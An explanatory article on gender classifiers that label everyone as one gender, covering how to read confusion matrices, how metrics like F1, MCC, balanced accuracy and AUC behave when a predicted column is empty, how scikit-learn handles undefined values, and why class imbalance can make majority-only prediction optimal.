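# Gender classifiers that predict only one gender: why it happens and how to detect it

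## Reading a table of actual against predicted gender

A gender classifier is a program that assigns a gender to a person from information such as a photograph, a first name or a piece of writing. Advertisers and social media companies use these programs, as do researchers comparing men and women in material too large to label by hand. Some classifiers fail by giving everyone, or nearly everyone, the same label. If most people in the data have that gender, most of the labels are right, and the failure is easy to overlook.

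A classifier's classes are the labels it can give. To choose between two classes, most classifiers compute a score, a single number for each person. As the textbook chapter *Score Functions, Calibration, and Fairness* explains, the score commonly represents the probability of one of the classes, and a threshold, often 0.5, turns it into a decision. With that threshold, a person whose score for "woman" is 0.62 is labeled "woman", while people with scores of 0.49 and 0.02 are both labeled "man".

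In an example test of 1,000 people who have stated their own gender, 900 are men and 100 are women. The base rate of a class is its share of a population or dataset, so the base rate of women here is 10%. Men are the majority class and women are the minority class. A contingency table shows the number of people in each combination of actual and predicted gender. For a classifier, this table is also called a confusion matrix.

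| | Labelled "man" | Labelled "woman" | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual men | men labelled correctly | men labelled wrongly | 900 |
| Actual women | women labelled wrongly | women labelled correctly | 100 |
| Column total | all "man" labels | all "woman" labels | 1,000 |

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) uses the same layout, with actual classes in the rows and predicted classes in the columns. Other authors swap the rows and columns, so it helps to check the layout before comparing two tables. The row totals count the examples of each gender in the test set, so they do not depend on the classifier. The column totals count how often the classifier predicted each gender. A row of zeros therefore means that the test set lacked that gender, and a column of zeros means that the classifier never predicted it.

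The table gives three measures. Accuracy is the share of all 1,000 people who are labelled correctly. Recall uses a single row, so recall for women is the number of women labelled "woman" divided by the 100 actual women. Precision uses a single column, so precision for the label "woman" is that same number divided by the total number of people labelled "woman".

### Three classifiers with the same accuracy

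Here are three classifiers tested on the same people. Each of them labels exactly 900 of the 1,000 correctly.

| | Useful: "man" | Useful: "woman" | Nearly single-class: "man" | Nearly single-class: "woman" | Empty column: "man" | Empty column: "woman" | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual men | 810 | 90 | 897 | 3 | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Actual women | 10 | 90 | 97 | 3 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
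| Column total | 820 | 180 | 994 | 6 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is 90% in all three cases, but recall for women is 90%, 3% and 0%. The useful classifier has a precision of only 50% for "woman", but a person it gives that label is five times as likely to be a woman as a person picked at random.

Galiyawala and Raval (2021), in *Person Retrieval in Surveillance Using Textual Query*, give a similar example with the proportions reversed. Of 100 people, 89 are women and 11 are men, and the classifier correctly identifies 88 of the women and one of the men. Its accuracy is 89%, but its recall for men is 9%. The accuracy gives a false impression, as Galiyawala and Raval warn, because predicting "female" every time would also score 89%.

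The more a table differs from the one expected if label and gender were unrelated, the more information the labels carry about gender. The expected count in each cell is the row total times the column total, divided by the number of people. For women labelled "woman" by the useful classifier, the expected count is 100 × 180 / 1,000 = 18, and the actual count is 90. For the nearly single-class classifier, the expected count is 0.6 and the actual count is 3, so its labels carry a little information, though this rests on three people. When the "woman" column is empty, both counts are 0. *Statistical Enumeration of Groups by Double Cosets* (2021) treats zeros in a table as a sign that two variables are related, because the expected table ordinarily contains none. A wholly empty column is an exception, because the table then matches the expected one in every cell and the labels carry no information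 about who in the test is a woman.

### Single-class output and constant classifiers

A classifier shows single-class output when it gives everyone in a test set the same label. A constant classifier, which gives the same label to every possible input, always shows single-class output. Other classifiers can show it too, because a test set contains only some of the possible inputs. Suppose a classifier labels 3% of all women and no men as "woman". The chance that it labels none of 100 randomly drawn women as "woman" is 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5%. With ten women in the test set, even a rate of 25% would leave the "predicted woman" column empty about 6% of the time. Single-class output is evidence of a constant classifier, but the strength of that evidence depends largely on how many members of the never-predicted class the test set contains.

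It also depends on which inputs they were. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, showed four models that process both images and text pictures of faceless or obscured figures at work, 60 for each of 15 occupations, and asked for a one-word guess: male or female. All four models answered "male" for every firefighter, construction worker, delivery driver and chef. A tester who had used only those pictures would have found an empty "female" column four times over. Yet the same models called between 60% and 88% of the makeup artists female, and they generally reported gender correctly where it was visible. None of them is a constant classifier. (The figures in these pictures have no true gender, so the answers have column totals but no rows to sort them into, and recall does not exist.)

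In an experiment at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Lindau and Nilsson (*Detecting Gender Bias in Course Evaluations*, 2024) trained classifiers to predict the gender of a course's examiner from students' comments. They took the examiners' actual gender from first-name statistics. On the Swedish comments, their random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached an accuracy of 84.069%, the same as a baseline that always predicts "male". They didn't publish a contingency table, but their rates imply that the random forest labelled every course male, including 438 with male examiners and 83 with female examiners. The table's "predicted female" column would therefore be empty, even though its "actually female" row contains 83 courses. Logistic regression, a simpler method, had a lower accuracy of 77% but correctly identified 16 of those 83 courses.

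Lindau and Nilsson nevertheless wrote that the forest "seems to perform better overall". When trained on equal numbers of male and female examiners, it did perform better, identifying 52 of the 83 women while logistic regression identified 42. On the full data, it was better only in accuracy. Even so, the forest trained on the full data is probably not a constant classifier. Random forests with the usual settings reproduce nearly all of their training labels, so this one would very likely predict "female" for many of the courses it was trained on. On the English comments, with grammatical tags added, another forest predicted "female" for only one of 385 courses, and that examiner was a man, so the predicted-female column had an entry even though the forest identified none of the women.

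A classifier can also favour one label heavily and still be informative. Jaiswal, Verma and Mukherjee (2023), in *Auditing Gender Analyzers on Text Data*, tested uClassify, a web service that guesses an author's gender, on 240,000 Reddit comments from men and as many from women. Recall was 95.1% for women and 13.4% for men, so the service labelled most men's comments female. But it labelled only 4.9% of women's comments male, so a comment with that label came from a man about 73% of the time, against a base rate of 50%. *Biological Sex Determination in Cadavers Using Deep Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a model with a milder skew, which mistook 17.05% of female skulls for male and 1.70% of male skulls for female, and attributes the difference to the larger number of males in the data. Both classifiers favour one column, but the proportions in the male and female rows still differ, which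 cannot happen when one column is empty.

If the test set contains only men, an empty "woman" column doesn't show that the classifier has failed, because a perfect classifier and one that always predicts "man" would both produce it. Recall for women is undefined, since it is zero divided by zero. According to *sklearn.metrics.confusion matrix*, the documentation of scikit-learn's widely used Python function for making these tables, the default is to include only labels that occur at least once among the actual or predicted classes. If every man in the group is labelled "man", the table therefore has a single cell and no "woman" column at all. Giving the function the full list of labels restores the missing row and column.

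### Labels nobody received and labels nobody could receive

Statisticians call a zero in a contingency table a sampling zero if the combination could have occurred but did not, and a structural zero if the combination cannot occur. *Statistical Enumeration of Groups by Double Cosets* gives pregnant males as an example of a structural zero. The zeros in the empty "woman" column of the running example are sampling zeros, because "woman" is one of the classifier's labels.

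Recall for non-binary people is usually a structural zero, because the system has no label for them. Systems that read gender from faces define the task as a choice between male and female, as *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) points out, and treat the two labels as fixed and mutually exclusive. In the audit by Jaiswal and colleagues, uClassify could answer only "male" or "female", so the non-binary authors formed a row without a matching column. The service labelled more than 91% of their comments female, and every label it gave them was wrong. A larger test set might put a few people into an empty "woman" column, but it cannot add a missing non-binary column. Retraining on better-balanced data will not help either unless someone adds the label.

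Adding a "nonbinary" label may not change much either. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025), researchers offered a labelling model "nonbinary" alongside "female", "male" and "unclear". The model used the new label for 332 of 5,675,715 figures in generated images, about one in 17,000, so the column was still almost empty even though it was no longer a structural zero.

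The two-way division is a little too simple. *Testing the fit of relational models* (2016) argues for more categories, separating combinations that are logically impossible from those that do not exist in the population under study, such as women in a sample of monks. A constant classifier is hard to place for a different reason. The label "woman" is on its list, but no input would ever produce it, and from the outside this looks the same as a rare label that happened not to come up. *Algebraic Bayesian analysis of contingency tables with possibly zero-probability cells* allows for such undecided cases, where a zero count is consistent with either a probability of zero or a small positive one. An auditor who can inspect the system can tell whether a zero is structural from the documented list of labels. Finding out whether a listed label is ever used requires testing more inputs or examining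 the scores.

### Gender as the prediction and gender as the grouping

Many audits use gender to group people instead of predicting it. Suppose a bank's model predicts who will repay a loan, and an auditor wants to know whether it treats men and women alike. The auditor makes one table for the 900 men and another for the 100 women, each with actual repayment in the rows and predicted repayment in the columns. If the same column is empty in both tables, the model made the same prediction for every applicant, but this doesn't show whether gender can be predicted.

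Both roles apply when nobody has recorded the applicants' gender and an auditor predicts it, from names for instance, then groups people by the result. Many American financial institutions are not legally allowed to collect applicants' gender, as Dong and Wang (2026) note in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*. They call the prediction imputation when it serves only to audit or describe existing practices and leads to conclusions about groups, not individuals. They hold that predicting gender always restricts people's freedom to define their own to some degree, but that the resulting measurements of discrimination against women can still be valid. If the classifier never predicts "woman", everyone falls into one group and the auditor has no second group for comparison.

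### Why the counts matter

Tables often show each cell as a percentage of its row, which makes recall easy to read but discards the row totals. The useful classifier in the running example has rows of 90% and 10%, then 10% and 90%. Those percentages would be the same in a test of 900 men and 100 women, where half of its "woman" labels are wrong, and in a test of 500 of each, where a tenth are wrong. The rows of a single-class table show 100% and 0% whether the test included five women or five thousand, although the larger test gives much stronger evidence that the classifier is constant. The model for cadavers misclassified 17.05% of female skulls, which could be 15 out of 88 or 30 out of 176.

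Counts also let a reader correct a mistake. *African Gender Classification Using Clothing Identification Via Deep Learning* (2025) reports a precision of 93% for women and 78% for men, and attributes the gap to unbalanced data. It also reports that 93 of 100 women and 47 of 60 men were labelled correctly, which shows that those percentages are recall. The same counts give a precision of 88% for "woman" (93 of 106) and 87% for "man" (47 of 54), so precision is nearly equal for the two labels.

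With a published table, others can also adjust results that depend on the classifier. *Analyzing Who and What Appears in a Decade of US Cable TV* (2020) counted faces in television news using a classifier with a recall of 93.8% for women and 98.8% for men. The classifier labeled 28.9% of the faces female. The paper used the error rates in its table to estimate how many faces were mislabeled, which raised the share to about 30%. This adjustment is impossible when the table's "woman" column is empty, because a classifier that labels everyone "man" gives the same total whatever the true share of women.

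## What summary measures show when one column is empty

Many evaluations report only summary measures, without the table of counts. Some of these measures look good even when the classifier has labelled everyone "man". To define these measures, let a be the number of men labelled "man", b the men labelled "woman", c the women labelled "man" and d the women labelled "woman", out of N people. In the running example, the rule "always man" gives a = 900, b = 0, c = 100 and d = 0. The last two columns below show the nearly single-class classifier and the useful one.

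| Measure | Formula | "Always man" | Nearly single-class | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (a + d) / N | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Recall, men | a / (a + b) | 1 | 0.997 | 0.90 |
| Recall, women | d / (c + d) | 0 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| Balanced accuracy | mean of the two recalls | 0.50 | 0.513 | 0.90 |
| Precision, "woman" | d / (b + d) | 0/0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F1, "man" | 2a / (2a + b + c) | 0.947 | 0.947 | 0.942 |
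| F1, "woman" | 2d / (2d + b + c) | 0 | 0.057 | 0.643 |
| Macro F1 | mean of the two F1 scores | 0.474 | 0.502 | 0.792 |
| Weighted F1 | mean weighted by class size | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.912 |
| Cohen's kappa | (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance) | 0 | 0.046 | 0.590 |
| Matthews correlation | (ad − bc) / √((a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)) | 0/0 | 0.104 | 0.625 |
| Chi-square | sum of (actual − expected)² / expected | undefined | 10.7 | 390 |

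### Measures that look good

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for one class, the positive class. If that class is "man", the rule "always man" has a precision of 0.90, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.947, slightly higher than the useful classifier's 0.942. Both make 100 errors, but correctly labelled women don't count towards this F1, and the constant rule labels 900 men correctly while the useful classifier labels 810. For any constant rule, the F1 of the class it predicts is 2p / (1 + p), where p is the base rate of that class, so with 95% men the F1 of "always man" would be 0.974.

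If the positive class is "woman", F1 is 0. An F1 score means little unless its author names the positive class. By default, scikit-learn treats the class coded as 1 as positive, so the same table can give 0.947 or 0 depending on which gender is coded as 1.

Weighted F1 is 0.853 because the F1 of 0 for women gets only a tenth of the weight. Someone who saw only this number would probably think the classifier was decent. Micro-averaged F1, which pools the counts for all classes before computing the score, is no better because it equals accuracy when it includes every label, according to scikit-learn's user guide.

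Macro F1, which gives both classes equal weight, is 0.474. That is better than the score of about 0.40 from tossing a coin for each person, though it still looks poor. Under a constant rule, macro F1 equals accuracy divided by one plus accuracy (here, 0.90 / 1.90), so a reader with only those two numbers can check whether they are consistent with an empty column. The nearly single-class classifier narrowly fails this check, with a macro F1 of 0.502 instead of 0.474.

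### Measures at chance level

Balanced accuracy is the average of the recalls for each class, so a classifier that labels everyone "man" scores (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. According to scikit-learn, if a classifier beats chance only because the test set is imbalanced, its balanced accuracy falls to one divided by the number of classes. A score of 0.5 shows that the labels carry no information about gender in this test, but not that one column is empty, because random labels also average 0.5. Recalls of 1 for men and 0 for women show that everyone was labelled "man".

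Cohen's kappa compares accuracy with the agreement expected by chance, given the row and column totals. For "always man", chance agreement is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, the same as the accuracy, so kappa is (0.9 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 0. According to the scikit-learn guide, kappa is meant for comparing human annotators, not a classifier with the true labels. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, and here the zero correctly shows that the classifier does no better than chance.

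### Measures that divide by zero

Precision for "woman" is undefined because the classifier gave nobody that label. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which runs from −1 to +1, is also undefined. It is the correlation between actual and predicted gender, each coded as 0 or 1, and a correlation can't be calculated when one of the two, here the prediction, never varies.

*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) rewrites the formula in a way that makes this easier to see. The MCC is the product of two factors:

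- recall for men + recall for women − 1, a quantity called Youden's J, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one
- √(actual men × actual women / (people labelled "man" × people labelled "woman"))

For the nearly single-class classifier, J is only 0.027, but the square-root factor is 3.9 because so few people received the label "woman". Their product, the MCC, is 0.10. When the column is empty, J is 0 and the square-root factor requires division by zero, so the MCC is undefined. Moving one woman into the empty column would make the MCC 0.095, and moving one man instead would make it −0.011, so a value near 0 is a reasonable substitute.

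The chi-square test of independence, which checks whether two variables are related, can't be computed when one column is empty, because both expected counts in that column are 0 and the formula divides zero by zero. Dropping the column doesn't help, because the remaining table has no degrees of freedom. Fisher's exact test, an alternative for small counts, returns a result, but the p-value is always 1 because only one table has those row and column totals.

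Chi-square is also unreliable when a column is nearly empty. It equals N times the square of the MCC, which gives 10.7 for the nearly single-class classifier and a p-value of about 0.001. But the expected number of women labelled "woman" is only 0.6, far too low for the approximation behind the test. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.016.

### Why AUC cannot reveal an empty column

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen woman gets a higher score for "woman" than a randomly chosen man. It depends only on the order of the scores, before a threshold turns them into labels. Suppose a model gives every woman a score of 0.4 and every man 0.1. Its AUC is a perfect 1.0, yet with a threshold of 0.5 it labels everyone "man". A model that gives everyone 0.1 produces the same contingency table, but its AUC is 0.5, because every comparison is a tie and ties count as half. Halving every score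 can also empty a column without changing the AUC.

A model can have a high AUC even when one column is empty, and real predictors can have an AUC above 0.5 while assigning almost no minority labels. A low AUC doesn't show that a column is empty either, since a model with useless scores may still assign both labels.

People sometimes compute AUC from predicted labels by mistake. Scikit-learn's ROC curve function accepts yes-or-no decisions as well as scores, and AUC computed from decisions equals balanced accuracy. For a classifier that always predicts "man", this gives exactly 0.5, even if the underlying scores separate men and women perfectly. *Plus ça change* (2014), a paper on predicting where proteins go in a cell, assigns an AUC of 0.5 to a classifier that always predicts the majority class. That is right for a rule that produces no scores, but not for every model that predicts only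 one class.

A compromise is to compute recall at every possible threshold. scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* (2026) added a function that does this for any measure. For the model with scores of 0.4 and 0.1, the function would show that recall for women is 0 at a threshold of 0.5 and 1 at a threshold of 0.3.

### What software returns for undefined values

When nobody has received a label, scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.precision_score* returns 0 for its precision and issues a warning. Users can set zero_division to 0, 1 or "nan" (not a number) to choose the value returned and turn the warning off. In the documentation's example, six items from three classes are all predicted to be in the first class. Precision for that class is 0.33, and for the other two it is 0, 1 or nan, depending on the setting.

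The choice matters most in averages, because the function leaves out nan values. For "always man", precision for "man" is 0.90, so macro precision, the plain average over the two labels, is 0.45 if the missing value is set to 0, 0.95 if set to 1 and 0.90 if set to nan. The useful classifier's macro precision is 0.74. Setting the value to 1 or nan therefore makes "always man" look better than a classifier that finds 90 of the 100 women, and the function gives no warning.

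The yardstick package for the statistical language R also leaves such classes out of multiclass averages. But according to its documentation (tidymodels, 2025), its warning lists how many actual members each omitted class had, so anyone who reads it can see that the classifier never predicted a class that was present in the data.

F1 is less sensitive to these settings. A copy of scikit-learn's source code on GitVerse shows that the library computes F1 directly from the counts. For "woman" this gives 0 / 100 = 0, so macro F1 is 0.474 whatever the setting. The F1 function also suppresses the precision warning, so a user who computes only F1 isn't warned that a column is empty.

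For the MCC, the same code returns 0 without a warning whenever the denominator is zero. In May 2024 a user reported this as a bug and argued that the result should be 1 when either the actual or the predicted labels contain a single class. A developer retitled the report *Add zero_division for single class prediction in MCC*, but the copied code still has no such setting. A value of 1 makes some sense if the test contains only men and the classifier labels them all "man", since every prediction is correct. But in the running example, a value of 1 would give a perfect score to a classifier that recognises no women.

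A value of 0 is better, but it hides the difference between an undefined correlation and a genuine zero. A classifier that labels 90 men and 10 women "woman" has an MCC of exactly 0 because it gives that label to the same share of each gender. Its column isn't empty and its accuracy is only 82%, but the MCC alone doesn't distinguish it from the constant rule.

Scikit-learn handles kappa differently. Kappa is 0 for "always man" in the running example, but it becomes 0/0 if the test set contains only men. In that case, *sklearn.metrics.cohen_kappa_score* returns nan with a warning by default, though users can choose another value in version 1.9 and later.

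### Comparing with the majority-class baseline

A majority-class baseline is a deliberately constant classifier that always predicts the most common class. Scikit-learn includes it as an option in DummyClassifier. In the documentation's example, the baseline is trained on four items, three of them in one class, and scores 0.75 on the same items. On the running example it would score 0.90, so reporting it next to a classifier's accuracy of 90% shows that the classifier is no more accurate than the baseline.

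The wrong baseline can make a one-gender classifier look useful. Another DummyClassifier option predicts labels at random, in proportion to the classes in the training data. If both the training and test data are 90% men, its expected accuracy is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, eight points below that of a classifier that always predicts "man". Even the majority-class option can mislead, because it uses the most common label in the training set. If most people in the training data were women, this baseline would predict "woman" for everyone and score 10% on the running example.

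The baseline for F1 on women is a classifier that always predicts "woman". Its precision is 0.10 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.18, three times that of the nearly single-class classifier.

Matching the baseline is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove that a column is empty. The useful classifier in the running example also scores exactly 90%. In the scikit-learn guide's example, which uses a dataset of flowers, a simple model scores 0.63 and the majority-class baseline 0.579. Changing one setting raises the model's accuracy to 0.94. When accuracy is close to a naive rule's, the guide suggests looking for unhelpful features, badly chosen settings or class imbalance.

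### The debate over MCC, balanced accuracy and AUC

Researchers disagree about which single measure to use when the classes are imbalanced. In *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (2020), Chicco and Jurman prefer the MCC to F1 and accuracy because it is high only when a classifier does well on all four cells of the table. *ESR Essentials* (2025), a set of recommendations for medical imaging, adds that the MCC stays the same when the positive and negative classes are swapped. F1 can change, and for "always man" it is 0.947 or 0 depending on which gender is the positive class.

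Chicco and Jurman also prefer the MCC to balanced accuracy, and argue for it with Tötsch in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* (2021). But Guesné, Hanser and colleagues point out in *Mind your prevalence!* (2024) that, unlike balanced accuracy, the MCC depends on the class proportions in the test set. They warn that the MCC may underestimate a classifier when one class is very common or very rare.

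If a classifier has a recall of 90% for both genders, its balanced accuracy is 0.90 whatever the proportions of men and women. Its MCC, however, is 0.80 with 500 men and 500 women, 0.62 with 900 men and 100 women, and 0.26 with 990 men and 10 women. In the last test, only 9 of the 108 "woman" labels are correct, so the low MCC is useful to anyone who intends to act on the labels. The MCC is much less useful for comparing classifiers tested on different populations. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (2023) finds that the size of either the MCC or Youden's J is hard to interpret in practice, and that the potential of the MCC may be overstated.

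*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* objects that the MCC can favour the classifier whose labels are more lopsided, which is directly relevant to nearly empty columns. Suppose a test set has 100 women and 900 men. One classifier labels 30 women and no men "woman", while another labels 80 women and 450 men "woman". Both have a balanced accuracy of 0.65, but the MCC is 0.53 for the first and 0.18 for the second. Many users would also prefer the first, whose "woman" labels are all correct, but it misses 70 women, compared with 20 for the second.

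The paper recommends expected cost, which weights each kind of error by how much it matters. If mislabelling a woman counts nine times as much as mislabelling a man, "always man" scores 900 on the running example and the useful classifier scores 180. With equal weights both score 100, and they also tie on accuracy. Balanced accuracy ranks classifiers in the same order as the nine-to-one weighting because the test has nine men for every woman. Choosing accuracy or balanced accuracy therefore means choosing how to weight the errors, though people usually don't say so.

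Another fix keeps the MCC but changes its denominator. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) adds a positive constant to the part that becomes zero when every label is the same, and rescales the result. As the constant grows, the measure approaches Youden's J. With a constant of 0.1, the nearly single-class classifier's score falls from 0.10 to 0.04 and the useful classifier's rises from 0.62 to 0.70. "Always man" scores 0 instead of the undefined 0/0, so software doesn't need to substitute a value.

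The dispute over AUC is partly about whether it depends on class proportions. Chicco and Jurman (2020) describe AUC as sensitive to class imbalance, and in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* (2023) they argue for the MCC as the standard measure. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) holds that AUC does not depend on class proportions. The definition supports this, because AUC always compares one woman with one man, however many of each there are. Having few women makes the estimate noisier but does not push it up or down.

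The same paper describes the MCC as too conservative, and gives an example in which three errors in ten predictions produce an accuracy of 70% but an MCC of only 0.36. The example isn't very convincing. Three errors in ten can give an MCC of 0.36 only if the more common class has six or seven of the ten members, so always predicting that class would be right 60% or 70% of the time. A low score seems fair for a classifier that does only slightly better than that, or no better.

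*Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to choosing measures for image analysis, bases the choice on the purpose. It describes balanced accuracy, the MCC and a normalised expected cost as attractive when the test set has the same class proportions as the population and the user wants to compensate for imbalance. When a column is completely empty, the choice among these three hardly matters, because each gives the classifier the same score as an uninformative rule if the undefined MCC is set to 0. AUC can still be anywhere from 0 to 1.

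### How many women the test set needs

If a classifier's true recall for women is r, the chance that it recognises none of n independently drawn women is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for r gives a 95% upper bound on recall of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For all but the smallest tests, the bound is close to 3 / n.

| Women tested, none recognised | 95% upper bound on recall |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
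| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A small test can be enough to refute a claim of good performance. A classifier with 50% recall would miss all ten women in a test only about once in 1,024 times, so missing all ten is enough to reject a claim of 90% recall. It doesn't prove that the classifier is constant, because no finite number of women brings the upper bound on recall down to zero. A single "woman" label, correct or not, would prove that the classifier isn't constant.

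The men in the test also provide evidence about whether a classifier ever predicts "woman". The nearly single-class classifier labels 3% of women and about 0.3% of men "woman". In a new test of 100 women and 900 men, it would label every woman "man" about 5% of the time, but the "woman" column would be empty only about 0.2% of the time, because the classifier would usually label at least one man "woman".

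Balanced accuracy is also unstable when the test includes few people of one gender. With ten women in the test, each one recognised adds five percentage points. A classifier with a true recall of 3% for women has about a one in four chance of recognising at least one of them, and recognising just one would raise its balanced accuracy from 0.50 to roughly 0.55 by luck.

The upper bound on recall for women applies only to women like those in the test, and it assumes that the cases are independent. Lindau and Nilsson's random forest recognised none of 83 courses with female examiners, which gives an upper bound of 3.5%. If some of those courses shared an examiner, or the same students commented on several of them, they provide less information than 83 independent courses, and the bound should be higher. Even with independent cases, a bound below 1% requires testing at least 299 women and recognising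 none of them.

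## When labelling everyone as the majority makes the fewest errors

A classifier that labels everyone "man" may be badly built, or it may be the most accurate one the inputs allow. If 90% of people are men and the inputs carry little information about gender, guessing "man" every time makes fewer errors than trying to pick out the women.

### Weighing the evidence against the prior odds

Suppose a classifier's only input is whether a person wears a necklace, and that 40% of the women and 10% of the men in the running example wear one. Necklaces are four times as common among women, but the wearers are 40 women and 90 men. Labelling every wearer "woman" instead of "man" would remove 40 errors and add 90. The most accurate rule is therefore to label everyone "man", with or without a necklace.

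Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the general version. Let x be everything the classifier knows about a person, f_W(x) how common x is among women and f_M(x) how common it is among men. Then:

P(woman | x) / P(man | x) = [f_W(x) / f_M(x)] × [0.1 / 0.9]

The left side is the odds that a person with inputs x is a woman. On the right, the first factor is the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence, and the second is the prior odds, here 1 to 9. A classifier makes the fewest errors by choosing the more probable gender for each x, so it should label someone "woman" only when the likelihood ratio is above 9. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) derives the same rule for any two classes. If no input has a likelihood ratio above 9, the most accurate classifier labels everyone "man".

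Weak clues can be enough when combined. If two clues are independent within each gender, their likelihood ratios multiply. A necklace (ratio 4) and another clue that is three times as common among women as among men have a combined ratio of 12, which is enough for the label "woman".

The textbook's example is predicting the sex of abalone, a kind of sea snail, from the number of rings on the shell. With equal numbers of each sex, the best rule is "male" for up to eight rings and "female" for nine or more, though it still makes many mistakes because the two distributions are so similar. With nine males for every female and the same distributions, "female" becomes the better guess only at about 39 rings, and the chance of a snail having that many is less than one in a billion. The best rule therefore labels practically every snail male, even though the rings carry as much information about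 sex as before.

### How many people the best rule labels "woman"

Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, worked out how often the most accurate rule predicts each class when the inputs follow normal distributions, or bell curves. They assume that each input has the same variance in both classes and that the inputs are independent within each class. The inputs can then be combined into a single score without losing any information about the class. The class separation, D, is the distance between the two classes' average scores, in standard deviations. The share of people given the minority label is:

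(1 − p) × Φ(β + D/2) + p × Φ(β − D/2), where β = −ln(p / (1 − p)) / D

p is the base rate of the majority class, ln is the natural logarithm, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. β is how far the unequal base rates move the cut-off, in standard deviations. It is zero when p is 0.5 and negative when men are the majority, which makes the label "woman" rarer. The first term covers minority members labelled correctly, and the second covers majority members labelled wrongly. The share depends only on p and D, however many inputs there are and whatever they measure.

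In the running example, p is 0.9 and ln 9 is 2.197. If D is 1, β is −2.197, so the rule correctly labels Φ(−1.697) = 4.5% of the women and mislabels Φ(−2.697) = 0.35% of the men. Per 1,000 people, it therefore labels about eight as women, of whom about 4.5 are women and 3.1 are men. The table also gives expected numbers per 1,000 people. For these distributions, AUC is Φ(D / √2).

| D | AUC | Women labelled "woman" | Men labelled "woman" | All labelled "woman" | Total errors |
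|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.98 | 77.9 | 11.5 | 89.4 | 34 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 46.1 | 16.1 | 62.2 | 70 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 7.6 | 99 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100 |

Even at an AUC of 0.76, the best rule makes only about one error fewer per 1,000 people than "always man". At D = 0.5, it labels roughly one person in 300,000 "woman". It isn't strictly a constant classifier, because a bell curve's tails never end and a sufficiently extreme score always gives a likelihood ratio above 9. But in any test of ordinary size, the "woman" column would be empty.

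Leino and colleagues call it saturation when the model always predicts the majority class. In their example, p is 0.75 and D is 0.5, and by the formula 98.8% of people get the majority label. Even a slight imbalance has a similar effect if the features are very weak. With 55% men and a D of 0.1, the model would label only about 2% of people "woman". But if the two classes are equally common, each receives half the labels whatever the value of D.

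The same paper tested the formula against four public datasets, chosen because they roughly fit its assumptions. It used Gaussian naive Bayes, a simple method that assumes the inputs are independent and follow bell curves. The next table shows how far the majority's share of the classifier's labels exceeded its true share, alongside the excess the formula predicts for the same p and D.

| Dataset | p | D | Excess from the formula | Excess observed | Accuracy |
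|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | 0.56 | 1.87 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 84.1% |
| Breast cancer | 0.63 | 1.81 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 94.2% |
| Diabetes | 0.66 | 1.15 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 79.9% |
| Drug consumption | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 75.6% |

The agreement is rough, but the two datasets with the weakest separation and most uneven classes have the largest excess. None of the datasets involves predicting gender and none comes near saturation, so they don't test the extreme case. The drug classifier's accuracy is 75.6%, below the 78% that a constant rule would score, so it isn't the best possible rule.

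In *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification*, Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué (2026) tested more severe imbalance by removing members of one class from a balanced genomic dataset until the ratio reached 100 to 1. Logistic regression and similar methods recognised 75% to 80% of that class at first and almost none at 20 to 1. At 100 to 1, logistic regression recognised none, while a random forest still found a few. The drop is somewhat steeper than the bell-curve formula predicts. A recall of 75% to 80% with equal classes corresponds to a D of about 1.3 to 1.7, which should give a recall of 6% to 17% at 20 to 1. A shortage of training examples probably contributed, since 400 training cases at 100 to 1 include only about four from the minority.

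Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué also propose an exact ratio beyond which every case falls in the majority class: e raised to the power κD²/2, where κ is the number of training cases divided by the number of features. This doesn't follow from their model, because their derivation treats the minority's average score as if it were the most extreme score possible. At the proposed ratio, their own error formula still gives a minority recall of exactly one half. If κ is 1 and D is 2, the ratio is 7.4 to 1. The running example exceeds this, yet the best rule still finds 46 of its 100 women. In their summary for the same two values, minority recall averages 33% beyond the limit. With bell curves, recall shrinks gradually towards zero but never reaches it.

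### Bias amplification

At D = 1, the best rule labels 99.2% of people "man" when only 90% are men. Leino and colleagues define bias amplification as the share of people a classifier assigns to a class minus the true share, so this rule's bias amplification is 9.2 percentage points. For "Always man" it is 10 points, the maximum in this population.

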